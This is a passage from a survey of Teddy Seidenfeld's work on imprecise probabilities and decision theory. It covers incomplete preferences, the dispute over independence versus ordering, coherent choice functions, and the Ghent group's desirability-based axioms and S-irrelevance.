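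Seidenfeld and colleagues reply that restricting the Pareto condition "is a move we are not willing to make". They want a theory of robust preferences, which hold under every probability and utility function under consideration, and they want the strict preferences that two Bayesians share to be a special case. They also assume that the partners have already talked and still disagree. They mention Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, in which people revise their opinions towards one another, as a rival account. If talking has changed nothing, a partnership that chooses B chooses an option that each partner considers worse even after hearing the other out.

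The theorem shows that the two demands conflict when beliefs and values both vary, but it does not determine which to give up. I find the Pareto condition compelling for a partnership meant to serve its members' preferences as they are, but much less so for a committee that is supposed to form a reasonable view of its own. When committee members favor an option for opposite reasons, their agreement is weak evidence that it is best.

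The dispute was also narrower in 1995 than it later became. Seidenfeld and colleagues accepted convex sets of probabilities when the utility function is fixed, and convex sets of utilities when the probability function is fixed. Seidenfeld's later objection rests on judgments that two events are independent, and it applies even when only probabilities vary.

### One person with gaps in her preferences

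The 1995 paper starts from preferences and asks what sets of probabilities and utilities could lie behind them. Its options are the "horse lotteries" of Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, acts that give a lottery with known chances in each state of the world. The standard theory assumes that an agent can compare any two of them. Seidenfeld and colleagues drop this assumption and keep three axioms, adjusted where necessary:

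- *Order.* Strict preference is transitive, and the agent prefers nothing to itself.
- *Independence.* She prefers one act to another exactly when she also prefers a mixture of the first with any third act to the same mixture of the second with it.
- *Continuity.* Roughly, strict preferences along a sequence of acts carry over to the limit when a further strict preference is there to support them. This excludes infinitely small preferences.

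The usual continuity axiom is too strong for an agent with incomplete preferences. It requires that if a prize ranks strictly between the worst and the best, the agent prefers the prize to some lottery mixing those two and prefers another such lottery to the prize. If the worst is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, an agent who is sure only that the prize is worth something strictly between them cannot rank any of these lotteries against it.

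Seidenfeld and colleagues then fill the gaps one act at a time. For each act, they find the range of values that the agent's preferences leave open, where a value is a chance of winning the best prize. They pick a number from that range and declare the act exactly as good as a lottery with that chance, making sure that each step preserves the axioms. In the end every act has a value, and different picks produce different complete rankings. The set of all rankings that can arise this way represents the original preferences. At least for acts with finitely many possible prizes, the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher value in every ranking.

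These valuations of acts form a convex set. The set may not be convex if each valuation must also split into a probability function and a utility function that is the same in every state. As with the partners, the average of two products is generally not the product of the averages, so a valuation halfway between two others may not split in this way. Two such pairs of functions fit the partners' shared preferences, but none in between do, so the set of pairs is disconnected as well as non-convex.

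A single agent can have the same problem. In one of their examples, she reports a few preferences about three states and a middling prize, then learns that the third state is ruled out. The pairs of probability and utility that fit her preferences include (0.415, 0.293) and (0.455, 0.379), but not their midpoint, (0.435, 0.336).

The representing set is not unique either. If a third agent joins the two partners and values every act at the average of their valuations, the shared preferences stay the same, because she has every preference that the partners share. Even two different convex sets of valuations can generate the same preferences, so Seidenfeld and colleagues use the largest set that does. Each valuation in it can also be split into probabilities and utilities in many ways if utilities may vary with the state. Savage, and Anscombe and Aumann, chose the split with constant utilities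 by convention. Seidenfeld and colleagues also look for such splits, but they do not claim that the resulting probabilities and utilities are the agent's actual beliefs and values.

Strict preferences keep some information that other approaches lose. An agent who is sure that an event E has a probability above 0.6 strictly prefers a bet on E to a sure 0.6, while an agent who is sure only that the probability is at least 0.6 does not. The two agents are indistinguishable in an earlier theory by Javier Girón and Sixto Ríos, which uses weak preference.

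#### Can every gap be filled?

Many philosophers now accept incomplete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports a common view that rationality constrains the judgments an agent makes but doesn't require her to judge every pair of options. It adds that most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, still require her preferences to be coherently extendible, meaning that it must be possible to complete them without violating any requirement of rationality.

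Seidenfeld and colleagues showed in 1995 that, for acts with finitely many possible prizes, an agent who satisfies the first three axioms can complete her preferences. This may not be possible if she must also value prizes the same way in every state, which they show using the 1989 theorem. Their example starts with two Bayesians who have different probabilities and who value a middling prize at 0.1 and 0.4. The only pairs of probability and utility functions that fit the preferences these two agents share are their own. Seidenfeld and colleagues then add a strict preference for the middling prize over a 10 per cent chance of the best prize, and another for a 40 per cent chance of the best prize over the middling one. The first preference excludes the agent who values the middling prize at 0.1, because she is indifferent between those options, and the second excludes the other agent for the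 same reason. The enlarged set of preferences still satisfies the axioms, including one that makes preferences among prizes the same in every state, but no pair with utilities that are constant across states fits it.

An agent's existing preferences can therefore satisfy every axiom even though she cannot complete them without breaking one. So Jeffrey's requirement is stricter than the axioms, at least for those who think values should not vary with the state. With a further axiom for states that may have probability zero, Seidenfeld and colleagues can guarantee only that utilities are approximately constant across states. For any finite list of prizes and any margin, however small, there is a fitting pair whose utilities for those prizes vary by no more than the margin across states that together are almost certain.

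### Giving up independence or giving up ordering

These theories drop completeness and keep independence. The more popular response to the paradoxes of decision theory was to relax independence instead. Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988) lists many works that do so, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. He argues that giving up independence leads to inconsistency when an agent makes several choices in a row, but that an agent can give up ordering, the requirement that preferences rank all options in a single transitive order, without this problem.

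The economist Maurice Allais supplied the standard case against independence. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a 10/11 chance of five million. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. But each option in the second pair is equivalent to an 11 per cent chance of getting the option with the same prize in the first pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of one million too.

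Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, gives a decision problem that makes the same point as Seidenfeld's but is simpler. The agent first chooses between an upper and a lower branch. She wins nothing on either branch unless an event with probability 0.11 occurs. If it does, the upper branch lets her choose between the sure million and the gamble, and the lower branch lets her choose between the gamble and nothing. The lower branch carries a small fee whatever happens.

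She plans by backward induction, starting from her last choice. On the upper branch she would take the sure million, so that branch gives her an 11 per cent chance of one million. On the lower branch she would take the gamble, which gives her a 10 per cent chance of five million, less the fee. She prefers the second prospect, so she chooses the lower branch.

Now suppose the gamble on the lower branch is replaced with the sum of money she considers exactly as good. This sum must be less than a million, since she prefers a sure million to the gamble. The lower branch therefore offers her an 11 per cent chance of less than a million, minus the fee, so she goes up. Replacing a later option with one she considers equally good has reversed her first choice. Seidenfeld regards this as incoherent.

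An agent who follows Levi's theory avoids such reversals. She considers two options equally good only if they have the same expected utility under every pair of probability and utility functions she allows. Exchanging two such options leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged. Options that she merely cannot rank are not equally good, so the principle does not apply to them. Gamma-maximin lacks this protection because it ranks all options by their lowest expected utility, and so keeps ordering while violating independence. The *Editors' Note* that introduced the journal's discussion of the paper in 1988 says that Seidenfeld shows that one proposal for abandoning ordering, Levi's, avoids these reversals. He did not show that every theory without ordering does.

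#### What to do about ties

The same issue included replies by Peter Hammond and Edward McClennen. Hammond opposed any weakening of expected utility theory, so he rejected both ways out. McClennen preferred to give up independence. In *Ordering and Independence* (1988), he objected that the principle about exchanging equally good options is too close to independence to be used against someone who rejects it. He also thought that an agent could be resolute, adopting a plan and then adjusting her later preferences to fit it.

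Seidenfeld answered that, if the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, the principle follows from two things she already accepts, backward induction and the assumption that a single ranking lies behind all her choices among plans. His proof depends on cases in which the agent faces a tie. Suppose the gamble and its cash equivalent are both available on the lower branch. At the start she clearly prefers to end up with the gamble, but when she reaches that branch she will have no preference between them, so she may not be able to count on herself to take it.

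Rabinowicz considers three answers. The agent might assume that she will stick to her plan as long as nothing better comes up, or she might treat each of the tied options as equally likely. Under either assumption, he argues, the proof is invalid. The third answer, a looser notion of which plans are feasible, repairs the proof, but then someone who violates independence has no reason to accept the premise about a single ranking. Seidenfeld replied in 2000 that Rabinowicz had overlooked the assumption of stable preferences. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000), Rabinowicz tried to answer the objection by clarifying what stability means.

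In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Katie Steele agrees that the treatment of ties is the critical issue, but finds the argument "much more persuasive" than its critics had. She uses it to separate prospect theory from Levi's theory for readers unmoved by the usual argument that people who violate expected utility theory can be led into a sure loss. The 1988 argument concerns exactly this contrast, so it supports that use, but only for someone who accepts Seidenfeld's view of ties. Steele also considers how his conclusions might be resisted.

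A more recent argument for independence doesn't rely on exchanging equally good options. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) lets chance decide which of two choices the agent will face. In Ellsberg's urn problem, suppose a fair coin determines whether she chooses between red and black, or between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". Someone with the usual strict preferences will pay a small fee for red in the first case and for "black or yellow" in the second, which gives her an overall chance of winning of one half. If she had taken the other option in both cases, her chance would also have been one half, whatever the urn contains, and she would have kept the fee.

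Gustafsson needs only fairly weak assumptions to condemn the Allais and Ellsberg preferences in this way. Defending the versions of independence that are strong enough for the standard derivation of expected utility theory requires notably stronger assumptions.

His argument assumes strict preferences, which an agent who follows Levi does not have in Ellsberg's problems because she finds the options unranked. But if she settles each choice by comparing the options' lowest expected utilities, which is how Vicig and Seidenfeld allow for the usual choices, she will also pay the fee in both cases. She then ends up with a plan that is worse than another under every probability function in her set. Giving up ordering in Levi's way protects her from the reversals Seidenfeld described in 1988, but not from every loss she could have foreseen.

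## Choice functions and the exchange with de Cooman and De Bock

The 1995 theory describes an agent by her preferences between pairs of options. Seidenfeld came to think that these are not enough, because two agents can have the same preferences between every pair and still rule out different options when choosing among three. He proposed describing an agent by a choice function, which gives the options she does not rule out from each menu. If several options remain, she is undecided between them.

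A rule is binary if its choices from pairs of options determine its choices from every menu. Maximality is binary because it rejects an option only when some single alternative beats it. Gamma-maximin is also binary because it ranks all options in one order. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is not binary, because in the earlier problem with a sure 0.4 it permits the sure amount against either bet alone but rejects it when both bets are available.

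### Two agents who agree about every pair

Suppose the sure amount is 0.6 instead, and two agents face the same menu. The first agent's credal set contains only two probabilities for F, 0.25 and 0.75, perhaps because she consulted two experts and thinks one of them is right. The second agent's set contains every probability from 0.25 to 0.75.

The two agents have the same strict preferences between any two gambles. The difference between the gambles' expected utilities changes along a straight line as p rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere in between. But their choices from the menu of three can differ:

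| p | Bet on F | Bet against F | Sure amount | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | bet against F |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | sure amount |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 | bet on F |

The sure amount is best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The first agent's set contains no probability in that range, so Levi's rule permits only the second agent to take the sure amount. Maximality permits both agents to take it.

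Levi would reply that the first agent's credal set is defective because it is not convex. But pairwise comparisons can also fall short when the set is convex.

### From Walley's theorem to coherent choice functions

Walley proved in his 1991 book that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options if the credal set is closed and convex and the menu includes every mixture of its options. Under those conditions, pairwise comparisons are enough to find the E-admissible options. Schervish and colleagues showed in their 2003 paper with Levi, *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, that this result can fail if the set is not closed.

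A forecasting problem shows why. Suppose the agent's set contains every probability p for F above 0.5 and up to 0.75. She must announce a forecast, and her penalty is the squared error. A forecast of 0.5 is not best under any probability in her set, so E-admissibility rejects it. But no other forecast is better under all of them. Any forecast above 0.5 is worse than 0.5 when p is close enough to 0.5. For instance, 0.52 is worse when p is 0.505. Maximality therefore permits 0.5. Allowing mixtures makes no difference, because choosing a forecast at random never has a lower expected penalty than announcing the average of the possible forecasts.

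In 2004, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld proved that any two different convex sets of probabilities lead to different E-admissible choices from some menu. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, extended this result to all sets, convex or not. They presented the paper at ISIPTA in 2007 and published it in *Synthese* in 2010. They call a choice function coherent if, for some set of probability-utility pairs, the permitted options are exactly those with the highest expected utility under at least one pair in the set. This is Levi's rule without his requirement of convexity.

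Their proof constructs a test menu for each probability function. The menu for a probability of 0.4 for F contains a sure 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if F, and a bet that pays 2/3 if not-F. If the probability of F is 0.4, all three options are worth 0.4. If it is higher, the bet on F is worth more than the sure amount, and if it is lower, the bet against F is worth more. So Levi's rule permits the sure amount only if the agent's credal set contains 0.4. When there are n states, the menu has n + 1 options. If two credal sets differ, one contains a function that the other lacks, and Levi's rule permits the sure amount in that function's menu only for the set that contains it.

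The theorem shows that a choice function contains all the information in a credal set of probabilities. It is less useful for finding out someone's credal set, because each menu tests for only one probability function, and an observer sees which option the agent takes but not which others she would have permitted. The 2025 paper on forecasts by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues overcomes the first difficulty by using a single menu, the range of possible forecasts.

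#### The axioms and their limits

Seidenfeld and colleagues also give axioms for choice functions. In words, they are:

- *Adding options.* Enlarging a menu never makes a rejected option acceptable. This condition comes from the economist Amartya Sen.
- *Removing options.* Deleting rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable.
- *Independence.* One menu beats another if the agent rejects everything in the second when the two are combined. It beats the other exactly when it still does so after she mixes every option in both with the same third option, in the same proportion.
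- *Mixing.* If she rejects an option when all mixtures of the menu's options are available, she also rejects it when they are not.
- *Continuity.* This is the 1995 continuity axiom, applied to menus instead of single acts.
- *Dominance.* Replacing an option with one that is at least as good in every state never makes another rejected option acceptable. Neither does deleting an option when one at least as good in every state remains.

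Gamma-maximin violates independence. Maximality violates mixing because, in the problem with the sure 0.4, it rejects the sure amount only if the agent may toss a coin between the bets. The case for the mixing axiom draws on the economist David Pearce's theorem that if no probability function makes an option best, some mixture of the others is better in every state. The coin toss is such a mixture, which is a strong reason to reject the sure amount when the agent can toss a coin. A defender of maximality can still answer that the mixture gives her no reason to reject the sure amount when she cannot choose the mixture.

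Every coherent choice function satisfies the axioms. Conversely, an agent who satisfies them chooses as if she had a set of probability and utility functions, but her utilities may be only almost constant across states, as in the 1995 theory. Seidenfeld and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a single utility function that is the same in every state, and say they intend to revise the axioms to avoid the approximation. They also assume finitely many states and treat each decision as a single choice among whole plans.

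### The Ghent group takes up the criticism

De Cooman and De Bock, who work at Ghent University, had based much of their research on desirable gambles. A gamble is desirable if the agent strictly prefers it to the status quo, and she prefers g to f exactly when g − f is desirable. A set of desirable gambles therefore describes only pairwise preferences. Seidenfeld had used such sets before Walley did, but he told the Ghent researchers that they needed choice functions if they wanted to take indecision seriously. In *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021), De Bock and de Cooman write that they began their work on choice functions "at his insistence".

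De Cooman first explored the connection together with Arthur Van Camp, then his doctoral student. In *Natural extension of choice functions* (2018), Van Camp, Miranda and de Cooman showed that binary comparisons cannot determine every coherent choice function. In *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017), they studied what the mixing axiom adds. The axiom leads to lexicographic probabilities, which are ordered lists of probability functions in which each later function only breaks ties left by the earlier ones.

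The exchange does not seem to have produced a joint research paper by Seidenfeld and either de Cooman or De Bock, although he edited the proceedings of ISIPTA 2001 with de Cooman and Terrence Fine. He did write *Exposing some points of interest about non-exposed points of desirability* with Van Camp alone. In it they translate the 1995 theory of pairwise preferences into the language of gambles and ask when a set of probability functions can reproduce a set of desirable gambles exactly. It cannot do so, for example, for an agent who thinks a coin is fair but also finds it desirable to win 1 on heads and lose 1 on tails, and so treats the coin as biased towards heads by an amount smaller than any positive real number. They also show that the 1995 method of extending preferences gives the same result as a more recent condition by Fabio Cozman.

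#### At least one rival is better

De Bock and de Cooman kept desirability but went beyond pairwise comparisons. In *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019), rejecting an option means that the agent strictly prefers at least one of its rivals, though she need not say which. When the agent with the two-point credal set rejects the sure 0.6, she is saying that the bet on F is better *or* the bet against F is better. A set of desirable gambles cannot express this "or", because it can only represent statements joined by "and".

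They call a set of gambles a desirable option set if it contains at least one desirable gamble, and describe an agent by all the sets she judges to be desirable in this sense. For the rejected 0.6, the set contains two exchanges, giving up 0.6 for the bet on F and giving up 0.6 for the bet against F.

The axioms follow from three principles about single gambles: the status quo is not desirable, a sure gain is desirable, and any positive combination of desirable gambles is desirable. For example, adding gambles to a desirable option set leaves it desirable. The least obvious axiom builds a new option set from two desirable ones. The new set contains a positive combination of every pair made up of one gamble from each set, and the proportions may differ from pair to pair. At least one pair consists of two desirable gambles, so the new set also contains a desirable gamble, even if nobody knows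 which it is.

De Bock and de Cooman then proved several representation theorems. In each, the agent rejects an option exactly when every member of some set ranks at least one other option above it. The table shows what the set contains in each theorem. A lower prevision gives each gamble's lowest expected value over a closed, convex credal set.

| Conditions on the choice function | Members of the representing set |
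|---|---|
| Basic axioms | preference orders, which may be incomplete |
| Basic axioms and continuity | lower previsions |
| Basic axioms, continuity and mixing | probability functions |

The last row is E-admissibility with a credal set that must be closed but need not be convex. The second row reduces to maximality when there is only one lower prevision. De Bock's *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for E-admissibility and for maximality. It uses a weaker form of continuity, under which the representing set no longer has to be closed.

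The new axioms imply Seidenfeld's conditions on adding and removing options. The counterpart to his independence axiom is the assumption that a preference between two options stays the same when the agent adds the same gamble to both or rescales both. The main change is that mixing is optional, so one theory can cover both maximality and E-admissibility. The 2019 paper also replaces his continuity axiom with a condition closer to Walley's work, under which a desirable option set must stay desirable after the agent subtracts some small fixed amount from every gamble in it.

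The new theory avoids the problem of almost constant utilities when its options are gambles, because their rewards are already in units of utility. This simplifies the mathematics, but it assumes a utility scale that Seidenfeld and colleagues were trying to derive from the agent's choices.

De Bock and de Cooman warn readers not to confuse the sets of probabilities in Walley's theory with those in Levi's. For the agent with the two-point set, for example, the largest set that fits her pairwise preferences is the whole interval from 0.25 to 0.75, but only the two end points fit all her choices.

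Newer work on desirability has moved towards belief revision. In *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* (2025), the agent accepts individual options, rejects them, or remains uncommitted, so the paper does not directly develop the theory of choice functions.

### Paying for irrelevant information

Seidenfeld's case against convexity rests on a requirement about independent events. If E and F are independent, an agent should never pay to use the outcome of E to choose between two gambles that depend only on F.

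Suppose two experts agree that E and F are independent. Under the first expert's probability function, P1, each event has probability 0.2, and under the second's, P2, each has probability 0.8. The agent can bet on F, bet against F, or make a composite bet, which is on F if E happens and against F otherwise. Each bet pays 1 if she wins. The composite bet wins if both events happen or neither does, so it is worth 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 under P1, and the same under P2.

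| | P1 | P2 | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on F | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bet against F | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Composite bet | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Each expert thinks one of the simple bets is better than the composite bet, but they disagree about which. If the credal set contains only P1 and P2, the composite bet is therefore not E-admissible, even when it is free. A convex credal set also contains the half-and-half mixture, under which the composite bet is worth 0.18 more than either simple bet, so Levi's rule permits her to pay up to 0.18 to consult E. The composite bet is worth more under the mixture because E and F are not independent there. Both happen with probability 0.34, whereas independence would require 0.25.

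Maximality permits the payment even without the mixture. The composite bet is better than the bet on F under P1 and better than the bet against F under P2, so neither simple bet beats it under both. With only these three options, she may pay up to 0.48.

Seidenfeld and colleagues published a medical version of the example. Two doctors disagree about whether a patient has an allergy and whether the day will be sunny, but both consider the two questions independent. Convexity makes it permissible to pay a fee of 0.01 and base the treatment on the weather, although both doctors reject that plan.

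They also point out that the result depends on treating the plan as a single choice. If the agent must first pay to learn the weather and then choose a treatment, they think their own rules and Levi's both forbid the payment, whether or not the credal set is convex. The bets on E and F suggest why. With the convex set, the probability of F ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 both before and after she learns about E, whatever she learns. Levi's rule would then permit either simple bet, so she could not be sure of following the plan that made the information valuable. The example is therefore a problem for convexity when agents can commit to a plan, but Levi can answer it when they cannot.

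#### What the requirement implies

De Bock and de Cooman learned of the requirement from handouts that Seidenfeld sent them. They named it S-irrelevance and treated its two directions separately. E is S-irrelevant to F if, for any two gambles f and g on F and any positive fee, the agent rejects the option that yields f if E occurs and g if it doesn't, minus the fee, when f and g are also available. They illustrate this with a patient in a Brussels hospital and the weather at the South Pole.

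De Bock and de Cooman proved that, under E-admissibility, E is S-irrelevant to F exactly when the two events are independent under every member of the credal set. Let P be a member of that set, and suppose the agent can buy a ticket on F at the price P(F). Under P, always buying it and never buying it both have an expected gain of zero. Buying it only if E happens has an expected gain of P(E and F) − P(E)P(F). If this is positive, consulting E is worth paying for, and if it is negative, she should buy only if E does not happen. If the events are independent, a composite gamble is worth a weighted average of f and g, which cannot be more than the better of the two.

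The requirement is much stricter under maximality with a single lower prevision. F must have an exact probability unless E is trivial, meaning that the agent is practically certain that E will happen or practically certain that it won't. The argument resembles the one for the two experts. If two members of the set give F different probabilities, there are gambles for which the composite is better than one simple gamble under the first member and better than the other under the second, so neither simple gamble rules it out. E may still have an imprecise probability, but if each event is S-irrelevant to the other and neither is trivial, both must have exact probabilities.

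De Bock and de Cooman extend this result to choice functions represented by sets of lower previsions. If the agent would bet both on and against E at some positive rate, however small, and E is S-irrelevant to F, then her choices among gambles on F must follow E-admissibility, Levi's rule. For example, a coin toss in Ghent that has nothing to do with what Seidenfeld will eat for breakfast is enough to make the rule apply to bets about his breakfast. De Bock and de Cooman call this result "amazingly strong" and see it as a possible argument for using E-admissibility everywhere.

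Their closing section also gives a reason to doubt the requirement, and at least one of them "isn't entirely convinced" by it. They ask why an agent who cannot compare f with g must consider the composite, minus a tiny fee, worse than one of the two. If her indecision comes from two experts, a good answer is that paying the fee is a mistake whichever expert is right. But this answer is not available to an agent who has incomplete preferences without thinking that one of several probability functions is correct. The theorem cannot supply another answer, because it assumes the requirement. A defender of maximality can therefore accept the mathematics and reject S-irrelevance as an account of what it means for two events to have nothing to do with each other.

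A rival account is epistemic independence, under which learning about one event does not change the agent's choices about the other. Van Camp, Blackwell and Konek (2022), in *Independent natural extension for choice functions*, extended it to choice functions and showed that neither it nor Seidenfeld's notion is more general than the other. Under E-admissibility, the two notions differ on the convex set generated by P1 and P2. Learning about either event does not change the set of probabilities for the other, so the events are epistemically independent, but the agent may pay up to 0.18 for a plan that uses one to bet on the other.
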